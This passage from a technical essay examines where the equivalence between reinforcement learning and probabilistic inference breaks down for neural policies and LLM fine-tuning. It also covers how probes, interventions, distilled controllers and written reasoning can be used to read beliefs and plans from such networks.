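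People who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But when a model made a large mistake, people who could see how it worked were less able to notice and correct for the mistake than people who couldn't. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them. Someone checking how a price was calculated may pay less attention to whether it is plausible for that apartment.

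### Which faults can readers find?

The size of a policy does not explain these results well. A two-feature model is about as small as a useful model can be, yet seeing how it worked did not help people catch its errors. Readers in the search-and-rescue study did badly with the raw text of decision paths, even though the paths were only a small part of a tree. A policy has to be small enough to read before people can find faults by reading it, but they can read a small policy and still not know what to look for.

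Training explains some of the difference. The people who found the Pong fault were experts in both the game and the method, and familiarity with formal methods did affect accuracy in the 2023 study. But that familiarity also came with overconfidence, and the exercises in the 2024 study made no clear difference. Knowing how the task can go wrong may matter more than knowing the notation, since an expert on Pong has reason to be surprised that a rule about hitting the ball leaves out the ball.

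Information overload is consistent with the results of the apartment experiments, and possibly with those for raw decision paths too. If overload is the problem, it may help to give people less to read at once and direct their attention. Showing people the board where two policies differed most did this and helped them reject bad updates. However, someone has to decide where to direct attention, and a program can do that only for differences it can already measure.

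The best explanation for the split is that people find faults more readily when the faults correspond to something named in the representation. In Pong, a rule referred to the opponent's paddle when it should have referred to the ball. In Diplomacy, one feature tracked the command that the agent had failed to learn. But nothing in a formal specification indicates that a rule is missing, and nothing in a pricing model indicates that an apartment is too unusual for it. Readers also tend to assume that an agent is sensible, and an omission can't overturn that assumption the way a visible reference to the wrong object can.

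This explanation is a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied the kind of fault while keeping the readers and the representation the same. The benchmark that Rachum and colleagues propose could be used to test it. A tree copied from the treasure-collecting agent would show that it goes to the nearest treasure, but not that clipped rewards caused this. A method that splits the agent's expected reward into its sources would show that large treasures count no more than small ones. If the hypothesis is right, splitting the reward should help more with that bug, and the tree should help more when an agent relies on the wrong object, as in Pong.

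Faults in a learned memory should be hard to find even in a very small controller, because the memory values have no names. None of these experiments tested whether people could find such faults.

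## Where does the equivalence fail when the policy is a neural network?

Nobody may be able to name the memory values of a finite-state controller, but the controller certainly has a memory variable, because the designer put one in the model. A neural policy need not have one. It computes its actions using thousands or billions of numerical weights, and nothing requires any of them to match a variable in a probabilistic model. Researchers still describe the training of neural policies as inference, and when they call the two "equivalent" they can mean any of three things:

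- Same best policy: the policy that is best for the inference problem is also best for the control problem.
- Same updates: each step of the inference algorithm changes the policy as a step of a standard control algorithm would, with the same guarantee of improvement.
- Same variables: the trained policy contains quantities that correspond to those in the model, such as a belief about which cell the robot is in.

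For a corridor robot that can see which cell it is in, likelihood and expected return rank policies in the same order, greedy EM makes the same updates as policy iteration, and the policy is a table with one entry per cell.

Toussaint and Storkey's proof does not depend on how a policy computes its probabilities, so it also applies to neural networks. Of any two networks, the one with the higher likelihood also has the higher expected return, so the same network maximizes both. The best network may still be worse than the best tabular policy if no setting of its weights reproduces the tabular one.

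### Expectation-maximisation with networks

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) adapted EM to neural policies. Its algorithm, MPO, does not need the transition probabilities. The agent acts, stores what happened, and trains a second network to estimate the expected returns Q(s, a) that EM would calculate from a model.

For each stored state, the E-step samples several actions from the current policy π and weights them to form a target distribution q:

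q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/η).

MPO sets the temperature η automatically so that q stays within a fixed average KL divergence of π. The M-step then trains the policy network to make the heavily weighted actions more probable, by maximising the average of log π_new(a | s) under q. A second KL limit keeps the network from changing too much at once. MPO exponentiates expected returns rather than individual outcomes, so it does not have the preference for the lottery that optimality variables produce.

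These updates can be much faster than those of ordinary EM. In the earlier two-action example with γ = 0.9, ordinary EM needed 44 updates to raise the better action's probability above 0.98. With the KL limit of 0.1 that Abdolmaleki and colleagues used, and a policy that matches each target exactly, the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.72, then to 0.90, and passes 0.98 on the third update. Adding the same amount to both Q-values does not change the ratio of their exponentials, so the future that both actions share no longer slows learning.

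With a tabular policy and exact Q-values, such an update never lowers the expected return, because in every state it moves probability towards actions with higher values. This guarantee can fail in several ways when the policy is a network.

The Q-values are estimates, so the network can rank actions in the wrong order. The true values of the two actions at the start are 5.3 and 4.7, and overestimating the worse one by 15% is enough to reverse them. Once the order is wrong, the size of the error hardly matters, because in this one-state example η adjusts until q reaches the KL limit. Even a tiny estimated advantage therefore raises the worse action's probability to 0.72. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found their way of estimating values stable in practice, but they note that it may have no guarantee of stability when a network stores the values.

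The E-step also uses only a sample of actions. If it draws 20 actions per state, it will miss an action of probability 0.01 in 82% of cases, however good that action is. The states are also sampled, from past behaviour. This makes no difference for a tabular policy, but a network has to compromise between states, and it may fit states that the current policy no longer visits at the expense of those it does.

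The network may be unable to represent even a perfect target. For continuous actions, MPO's policy network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, which has a single peak. Suppose a robot can avoid a pillar equally well with a steering action of −1 or +1, and the E-step puts half the weight on each. The Gaussian that best fits these actions has a mean of 0, so its most probable action drives the robot into the pillar.

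Optimisation is also incomplete. MPO's E-step improves the policy for one step and assumes the old policy afterwards, and its M-step takes a limited number of gradient steps. EM allows partial steps as long as each raises the lower bound on the log-likelihood, but a gradient step calculated from a small batch of states may raise the bound for that batch and lower it for other states. The KL limit in the M-step reduces this risk, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that it made training much more stable.

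Given exact Q-values and sufficiently small steps, a variant of MPO provably increases the regularised return of the target q steadily until the gradient vanishes, which may happen at a local maximum or at the limit of what the network can represent. This return is never lower than the network's own return, so the proof does not exclude an update after which the network itself does slightly worse.

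In experiments, MPO worked well without the guarantee. On 18 simulated control tasks with the same settings throughout, it needed fewer than 1,000 runs on average to reach its best performance. On a parkour task, it matched PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, after about 70,000 runs, while PPO needed a million. It did less well on five Atari games, where it tied for the best score in Pong but scored 10,317 in Q*bert, while the strongest competitor scored 23,784. These results are good evidence for the algorithm, but they depend on its engineering as much as on its derivation from EM.

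### One network for every situation

A planner that infers its actions afresh searches for the best action distribution in the current state, and can keep computing until the answer is good enough. A policy network uses the same weights in every state, and training searches for the weights with the best average result over a dataset of states. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, call the first approach iterative inference and the second amortised inference. The second is "amortised" because the computation for inference is spread over many later uses.

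That average can hide a serious local error. Suppose a very small network receives a single number x, and its probability of going right can only rise with x, fall with x, or stay constant. Inference in each situation gives these targets:

| Situation | Share of the data | Inferred probability of right | Network's probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 45% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| x = 2 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.86 |
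| x = 3 | 45% | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The network's output cannot fall and then rise again, and its best fit to the targets is a constant 0.86. This is slightly off in the two common situations and badly wrong in the rare one. An auditor who checked only the inferred targets would miss the error, because it arises when the network is fitted to them. A larger network could fit all three targets, but similar errors can occur in any situation that is rare in the training data or absent from it.

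Inferring the action afresh in each state usually requires a model of the environment and takes time before every action. Millidge and colleagues say that most planning algorithms work this way, while most model-free reinforcement learning relies on a trained network. They suggest combining the two by starting from the network's answer and refining it only in states where the network is known to do badly.

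### Requesting a high return

Return-conditioned models, such as the Decision Transformer, are another way to turn control into prediction, and they fail even if the network learns its task perfectly. They train on recorded runs to predict the next action from the situation and the return the run eventually achieved. To use one, someone enters a high return and carries out the action it predicts.

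Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of safe choices, which pay 1, and plays of the earlier lottery, which sometimes pays 3. Every recorded run with a return of 3 is a lottery run, so when the user requests a return of 3, the model always gambles and earns 0.75 on average instead of 1. Conditioning on the optimality variable caused the same mistake to a lesser degree, with the agent gambling 68% of the time.

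A target return of 1 would give the right action here, because only the safe choice returns exactly 1. Other tasks may have no such target. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling task where one action always returns 1, and another returns 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. If the recorded runs use each action equally often, a third of those with a return of 1 are lucky gambles. A model given a target return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is −0.17.

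More data cannot help, because the model has already learned the correct probabilities. When Paster and colleagues increased the training data for a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 from 250,000 frames to 5 million, the return-conditioned model did no better. They also prove that a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome if and only if knowing that outcome would not help anyone predict what the environment does next. The return does not meet this condition in the lottery, because a return of 3 means that the ticket won. They argue that the problem had attracted little notice because most standard benchmarks are almost deterministic.

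Their repair, ESPER, trains the policy on average returns instead of each run's own return. A network sorts the recorded runs into groups, and its training penalises any grouping that helps a second network predict the environment's next state. Each run is then labelled with its group's average return. In the lottery example, the safe runs would get the label 1 and the lottery runs 0.75, whether or not the ticket won. Requesting 1, the highest label, then leads to the safe choice.

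ESPER earned the maximum of 1 in the gambling task, where the best result from return conditioning was −0.02. In 2048, it won 81% of games, compared with 57% for return conditioning and 70% for CQL, a method that learns expected values. In Connect Four, against an opponent who sometimes failed to block, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1. (The paper gives two inconsistent scores for return conditioning there, 0.8 and 0.2.) ESPER must learn a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and how it groups the runs.

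*Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) still selects runs by return but limits the strength of the selection. It draws small batches from stored runs and trains the policy on the best few in each. In the lottery data, where 50% of runs are gambles, keeping the better run from each pair lowers that share to 37.5%, so the policy moves towards the safe choice. Keeping the best of eight raises it to about 66%, because a batch of eight will often contain a winning ticket. The paper accepts some preference for risk as a drawback of this kind of selection and controls it through the batch size and the number of runs kept. The method needs no value network, but it does not remove the error, whereas ESPER does when its groups are right.

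### Fine-tuning a language model as inference

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its actions are tokens, the words or parts of words that it can add. Developers often fine-tune a model by rewarding good replies while penalising divergence from the original model π₀. The objective is

E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a complete reply, r(x) its reward and β the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the policy that maximises this is

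π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The entropy bonus in Levine's derivation is the special case where the prior is uniform.

Suppose a question has one wrong answer, which the original model gives with probability 60%, and two right answers, A and B, with probabilities 30% and 10%. Right answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong answer earns 0. With β = 0.5, the posterior probabilities are 17% for the wrong answer, 62% for A and 21% for B. As β approaches zero, they approach 0%, 75% and 25%. A remains three times as probable as B because the two have the same reward.

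Without the penalty, any mixture of A and B would be equally good, including always giving A or always giving B. If one reply had even a slightly higher reward than all others, the best policy would always give that reply. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the lottery error does not arise for a model that only writes a reply. It can arise when the model is an agent that uses tools, since websites and programs may respond unpredictably. De Vries and colleagues find that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, is risk-neutral. GRPO generates a group of replies to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group's average. DPO, which trains on pairs of replies with one marked as better, has a limited preference for risk.

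MPO takes the updated policy as its new reference after each iteration, so it keeps moving towards the actions with the highest estimated value. This kind of fine-tuning normally keeps the original model as the prior throughout and should stop at the posterior. If developers reached the posterior exactly, made it the new prior and repeated the process with the same rewards, ten rounds would have the same effect as one round with β divided by ten.

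Korbak and colleagues consider the Bayesian view useful mainly because it separates choosing a target from reaching it. A model can behave badly because the reward defined the wrong posterior, or because training failed to approximate the right one. They also note that a network may be unable to represent the posterior. An alternative is to leave the original model unchanged and do the inference afresh for each prompt, for example by generating replies and discarding unacceptable ones. The Bayesian view also doesn't explain some features of training, such as why reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model.

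### How far trained models are from the posterior

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves that a policy's shortfall from the best possible score is exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the posterior. So among the policies a network can represent, the one with the highest score also has the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. This divergence is hard to measure because the posterior's normalizing constant, Z, is a sum over every possible reply. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing properties of trained models with those the posterior should have.

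One such property is diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the exact optimum gives some probability to every action the original policy might take, and concludes that regularisation prevents collapse. But studies cited in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) report that trained models often lose diversity.

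The shortfall formula helps to explain how both can be true. In the example with two right answers, a model that always gives answer A falls short of the optimum by 0.24 when β is 0.5, but by only 0.014 when β is 0.05. At the smaller β, the optimum is still diverse, but reaching it barely improves the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward part of the objective, which the penalty can oppose but not remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more.

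Random sampling can start the collapse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a test with three equally correct answers that began with equal probability. Within 300 training steps, GRPO converged on a single answer. Each correct sample is reinforced equally, so an answer that is sampled more often by chance in one batch becomes more probable and appears more often in the next. Maximizing expected reward cannot correct this drift, because every mixture of the three answers has the same expected reward.

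The network's limits may add to the problem. Suppose it can represent either a varied policy that is right 98% of the time or a repetitive one that is right 99% of the time, and the repetitive policy's KL divergence from the original is 0.3 higher. With β = 0.1, the extra divergence adds a penalty of 0.03, which is more than the 0.01 gained in accuracy, so the varied policy scores higher. With β = 0.01, the added penalty is only 0.003, so the repetitive policy scores higher. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this effect for networks that cannot reach the target, and presents it as a qualitative prediction.

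A larger β does not fully solve the problem, because the penalty uses KL(π ‖ π₀), which penalizes omissions only lightly. Suppose the original model solves a problem by one method 90% of the time and by another 10% of the time. If training cuts the second method to one in a thousand, KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.10 and the reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is 0.37. If training cuts it to one in a million, KL(π ‖ π₀) barely changes, while KL(π₀ ‖ π) rises to 1.06. *ARMOR* (2026) reports this asymmetry in trained models. Raising β sharply reduced KL(π ‖ π₀), but KL(π₀ ‖ π) fell much more slowly, which suggests that the models had dropped some of their original ways of reasoning.

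*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept declining without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserved some of it but lowered accuracy on the training problems. The penalty is worthwhile if the original model is already capable, but it may keep a weak one from learning.

The equivalence also fails because one network handles all prompts. If no sampled answer to a question earns a reward, there is no reason to prefer one answer to another, so inference on that question alone would leave the original distribution unchanged. But *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that answers became less diverse even on unsolved questions, an effect it calls a transfer of diversity degradation. During training, the models eventually solved fewer questions than repeated sampling from the original model did.

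When the right answer is rare, sampling can fall far short of exact inference. With β = 0.05, a reward of 1 multiplies a reply's weight by e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the only right answer has an original probability of one in a billion, its posterior probability is about 33%. Training that samples a million replies has a 99.9% chance of never producing it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that nobody computes the exact optimum by listing replies, and that PPO is one way of approximating it.

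Some departures come from how programmers implement the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over the model's own replies, and an obvious method is to estimate this average from samples and differentiate the estimate. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that the resulting gradient is zero on average. This gradient omits how changing π changes which replies the model produces, so the penalty does not keep the model close to π₀. GRPO's usual estimator, k3, does have an effect, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that its gradient is also wrong on average.

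The error changes where training stops. Suppose two replies have original probabilities of one half each and rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. The posterior gives the better reply a probability of 88%. On average, the gradient of k3 equals that of the reversed divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), and training that follows this gradient exactly stops at 81%. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. The standard deviation is about 0.5 for a question that the model answers correctly half the time and 0.1 for one it gets right 1% of the time, so the penalty is five times weaker relative to the reward on the harder question. A published value of β is therefore not enough to determine the posterior.

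*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends putting the penalty into the reward until software libraries correct the estimator. It also reports that the same training recipe gives different results in three libraries because they average the loss differently by default. An auditor would therefore need the code as well as the formula to know which objective shaped a model.

The length of training also affects whether the equivalence holds. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that random variation accumulates over long runs and degrades the target distribution, whichever algorithm developers use. Many runs stop well before they converge, which is another reason not to treat the result as a posterior. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training once the model had diverged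 from its starting point by a certain amount. At the same divergence, models trained with the penalties scored higher on the reward used in training, but no higher on the true reward it stood for.

### Why the variables need not be there

Even if a network matched the posterior exactly, that would not give it the same variables as the model. MPO's M-step scores a network only on the probabilities it gives to actions, and the KL penalty in fine-tuning compares only the probabilities of replies. Neither depends on how the network computes those probabilities.

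Two networks get the same score if their action probabilities agree on the training data, as with the finite-state controllers that act alike despite different memories. The objective therefore doesn't favour a network that tracks the probability of being in cell 3 over one that produces the same probabilities by memorising an action for each sequence of sensor readings.

In fine-tuning, "Bayesian inference" describes how the model's distribution over replies after training relates to its distribution before training. It does not imply that the model represents its prior, the reward or a belief about whether a reply is good, or that it applies Bayes' rule while writing. A network might learn to represent these quantities because doing so is an efficient way to produce the right outputs, but testing this requires experiments on its internal activations.

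## Can beliefs, plans or reasons be read from a neural policy?

A neural network turns its input into an action through a series of intermediate numbers, its activations. An auditor can study those numbers, study a simpler copy of the network, or, if the policy is a language model, read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Each of these methods can describe a policy accurately but leave out what causes its behaviour.

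### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that predicts a quantity from a network's activations. To test whether a network controlling the corridor robot keeps track of where the robot is, a researcher records the activations over many runs, calculates the correct belief state at each step with Bayes' rule, and fits a linear probe to predict the belief state from the activations. If the probe also works on new runs, the activations contain information about the belief state.

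A network may not use a belief that a probe can read from its activations. Suppose two activations, u and v, always equal the probability that the robot is in cell 3. The robot goes up whenever u is above one half, and v has no effect on what it does. A probe that reads v is still right at every step. Changing the activations during a run shows which one the network uses. When the belief is 0.97, setting u to 0.1 makes the robot go right instead of up, while setting v to 0.1 changes nothing.

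Interventions like this are a stronger test than probes, but they need a control. A large change to almost any activation can disrupt a network, and the disruption may resemble the predicted effect by chance. Researchers therefore also try random changes of the same size.

### Beliefs in networks trained to predict

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, on 14 tasks whose best solution is known. In one kind of task, the network predicts the tosses of a coin whose bias changes between episodes. The best predictor only has to remember how many heads and tails it has seen in the current episode.

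After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. The researchers then fitted translators between the two kinds of memory. Translating a network's memory into the optimal agent's preserved the outputs well, but the reverse translation was sometimes inaccurate. The optimal agent has the same memory after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may store the two sequences differently because nothing in training rewards it for merging them.

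In the bandit tasks, the memories of untrained networks often matched the optimal agent's about as well as those of trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a random recurrent network in effect memorises its inputs by ending up in a different state for every history. A flexible translator can then calculate the counts from that state, even if the network never did. A successful translation is therefore weak evidence that the network has computed a belief, unless the translator is too simple to do the calculation or fails on an untrained network.

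*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used linear probes, which can compute much less on their own. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences from processes with three to five hidden states. For one process, the correct beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and a linear probe recovered that fractal from the network's activations. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the probe did not recover the pattern.

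Another process repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. Both random bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network could treat the moments before them alike when predicting the next bit, but it has to distinguish them to predict the third bit later. The network had kept this information before it was needed. Distances between beliefs in the network closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not those between the correct next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

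Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these beliefs or updates them by Bayes' rule. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Good predictions therefore do not guarantee that a linear probe will find a belief.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) added interventions and tested six open language models. They gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden processes. Most of the processes were newly designed, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, and linear probes then recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

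Part of the probes' high R² came from structure that has little to do with the belief. For three of the four families of processes, probes still did surprisingly well when the letters were independent of one another, which left no hidden state to track. They did better on the real sequences for most processes.

The interventions are better evidence. The researchers replaced the activations at the last ten letters with those their fitted formula associates with a different belief. In the last third of the network's layers, this swap made the model predict roughly what the new belief implies, about as accurately as the unmodified model predicts from its own belief. Installing an unrelated belief did not have this effect. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar result for a transformer that tracks separate beliefs about interacting agents.

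Every belief implies a prediction for the next letter, so an intervention on the belief also changes that prediction, and the new prediction alone might produce the effect. Balcells and colleagues changed the parts of the belief that don't affect the next-letter prediction and detected the change in later layers, but they could not establish whether it affects predictions beyond the next letter.

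A policy may also need less information about the state than a predictor does. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that a recurrent policy needs to store only the part of the belief that determines the best action, which it identifies with how the expected return would change if the state changed. The corridor robot shows the general idea. With the values used earlier for "right" and "up", going up is better whenever the probability of cell 3 is above 0.47, so the robot needs to know only which side of 0.47 its belief is on to choose its next move. A policy may therefore be acting as well as possible even if a probe fails to find a full belief in it.

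### Plans in a box-pushing game

The best evidence that a neural policy forms plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies DRC, a recurrent network that repeats its internal computation three times before each move. DRC was rewarded for solving levels, and was never given a model of the game or explicitly trained to plan.

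The researchers trained two kinds of probe for each square of the board. One predicts whether the agent will later step onto the square, and from which direction. The other predicts whether the agent will push a box off the square, and which way. Each probe has 160 parameters and reads only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer of the network, so it cannot do much planning itself. These probes did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations.

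The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one level, the arrows first showed an appealing but infeasible route, then changed to a longer, feasible one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the time the probes began to work well.

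To test whether the plans cause the moves, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. The agent normally takes the short route. During play, the researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the direction needed to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate over 200 levels of each type for each of the network's three layers.

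| Route changed | Pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe's patterns sent the agent along the long route much more often than random patterns, which did so about 30% of the time. The probe's patterns also redirected the agent for a whole level while leaving it able to finish. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the information the probes decode.

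In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read another DRC network's plans without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square. The researchers inspected all of them and identified 59 that represent future movement, such as "a box on this square will go right". Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

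They also tested how often their channels and earlier probes could be used to make the agent take a specific different action. Changing the channels for box movement worked 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for the corresponding probe. For agent movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, as v did in the corridor network. A probe can therefore detect a real plan without showing precisely where the network stores it.

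Because the researchers knew where the plan is stored, they could work out how some of the network's weights construct it. Some weights start a route beside a box or target, and others extend it one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. To test this account, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which should keep longer routes stable. The agent then solved a level on a 40 by 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

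The analysis also found that the activations along a route do not reflect its length, even though each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. In ordinary levels, an auditor who saw only the agent's behavior would have difficulty telling it from an agent that prefers short routes.

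Other policies may be hard to interpret in this much detail. DRC's activations are laid out like the board, so each position has an obvious meaning, as the turtle's wall readings did. Even so, the researchers could not label 21 channels. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

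### Values that do not drive the choice

Probes have led to less secure conclusions about language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen used probes to predict which animal a model would name in its next sentence. The best models scored near 0.6 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. They then replaced the activations with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, but this did not affect the model's choice as it should have if the activations encoded a plan. They consider planning unlikely in this case, though they note that an intervention can also fail because it misses some of the relevant features.

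Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a similar gap in language models that act as agents. They trained probes to rank the available actions by value in two tasks. In the first, a model moves around a 5 by 5 grid and sees only the adjacent cells at each step, but its prompt includes its earlier observations. An action's value depended on the length of the shortest path to the goal after that action, given what the model had seen so far. In the second, the model shops on a simulated website, and an action's value was the average reward from 40 simulated continuations.

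The models chose a worse action while the probe identified the better one in 34% to 58% of grid states, depending on the model, and in 40% to 44% of shopping decisions. They chose well while the probe was wrong in less than 2% of grid states and 8% to 13% of shopping decisions. Using the probe to predict the weakest model's moves in the grid would therefore have given the wrong answer at least 58% of the time.

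Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the values of actions but do not reliably use them. Alternatively, the activations may contain a good map, and the probe, which was trained on the correct answers, may do part of the evaluation. The researchers point out that the probes were also right when the agent had to detour around an obstacle, where the straight-line distance is misleading. This makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

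Changing the activations by the amount the probe implied had little effect on the models' choices. The researchers had more success with a method that learns how activations differ when the values of actions differ, for example because a map cell is blocked instead of free. Applying those differences in later layers shifted choices towards the better action. In the grid, the weakest model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%. The other two gained 6 and 9 percentage points on 100 maps, which could partly be chance. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with valid ones, so the changed activations may not account for the whole improvement.

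The models in this study are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may use their values more consistently. Still, the study shows that a probe can correctly identify the better action when the agent will take a different one, so an auditor should not treat a probe's reading as the agent's reason.

### Copying the network into a controller or a tree

An auditor can build a structured copy of the network and read that instead of interpreting activations. For recurrent policies, the copy is usually a finite-state controller. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), Koul, Greydanus and Fern add components to a trained network to restrict its memory and observations to discrete values, leaving the rest of the network continuous. Running the modified network shows which memory values occur and which values follow each one.

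In the tiger problem, for example, a network might store a number that rises by about 1 whenever the agent hears the tiger on the left and falls by about 1 whenever it hears it on the right. Rounding this number, so that 0.9 and 1.1 both become 1, gives the controller with the values "level", "left one ahead" and "right one ahead".

Researchers then often reduce the controller to the smallest one that behaves the same way. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that this reduction can merge memory values with different meanings. They instead simplify the larger controller only in ways that preserve the policy's key decision points. They tried this on seven Atari games and three control tasks, and report insights that had previously gone unnoticed.

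Much work on copying policies without memory builds on VIPER, a method that Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, which fits a decision tree to a network's actions. A tree trained only on the network's runs can go wrong after its first mistake, because it reaches states that the network never entered. VIPER therefore runs the tree, labels the states it reaches with the actions the network would have taken, adds them to the training data and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a bad action would greatly reduce future reward, so that a small tree's few splits are used for the decisions that matter most.

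This weighting is meant to increase a copy's reward, which is different from fidelity to the network. The RoadRunner tree, for example, earned more reward than its network but agreed with it in little more than half of states. Some copies also fall short on reward, as those for Seaquest did.

### What a check on the copy proves

A description of a network can have high fidelity and still miss a fault. Suppose a network plays the tiger problem exactly like the lead-of-two controller, except that a flaw in its memory makes it open the left-hand door if the readings are level after six listens, when the controller would listen again. Only 1.7% of rounds reach that point, so the two agree on 99.5% of all decisions.

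A model checker will correctly calculate that the controller meets the tiger 3.0% of the time. The network meets it 3.8% of the time, because opening the left-hand door when the readings are level is wrong half the time. A correct check of the controller therefore understates the network's failure rate, and reading the controller would not reveal the discrepancy.

One can still draw a limited conclusion about the network. Imagine running the network and its copy side by side with the same luck. They go through the same states until they first choose differently, so any difference in their outcomes has to follow a disagreement. This gives

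network's failure rate ≤ copy's failure rate + chance of at least one disagreement in a run.

In the example, the limit is 3.0% + 1.7% = 4.7%, and the true rate of 3.8% is below it. The limit becomes less useful as runs get longer. If the two disagree on one decision in a thousand, the last term can reach 5% for a run of 50 decisions and 100% for a run of 1,000. The disagreement rate also has to be measured on the network itself, under the conditions in which people will use it. Seeing no disagreements in 3,000 independent decisions gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in a thousand.

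The alternative is to deploy the copy instead of the network. The guarantees that Hudák and colleagues obtained for their copied controllers apply in full to anyone who runs those controllers. However, a copy may earn less reward than the network it replaces.

Even when the copy and the network agree on actions, the network also may not contain anything like the copy's memory values. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes two stricter tests, using transformers trained on hidden processes that the experimenters know exactly. First, the states extracted from a transformer must predict the transitions in new data. Second, moving the activations from one state to another must change the transformer's predictions as the extracted model implies. A copy that passes both tests describes the network's internal process as well as its behaviour.

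### Written reasoning as a hidden variable

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and this text, often called a chain of thought, seems to offer a policy that explains itself. In probabilistic terms, the text is a hidden variable. If x is the question, z a reasoning text and y the answer, then

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

The sum runs over every text the model might write. A training set usually contains questions and correct answers but no reasoning, so a developer can use EM to make the correct answers more likely. The E-step finds texts that probably led to the correct answer, and the M-step trains the model to write such texts more often.

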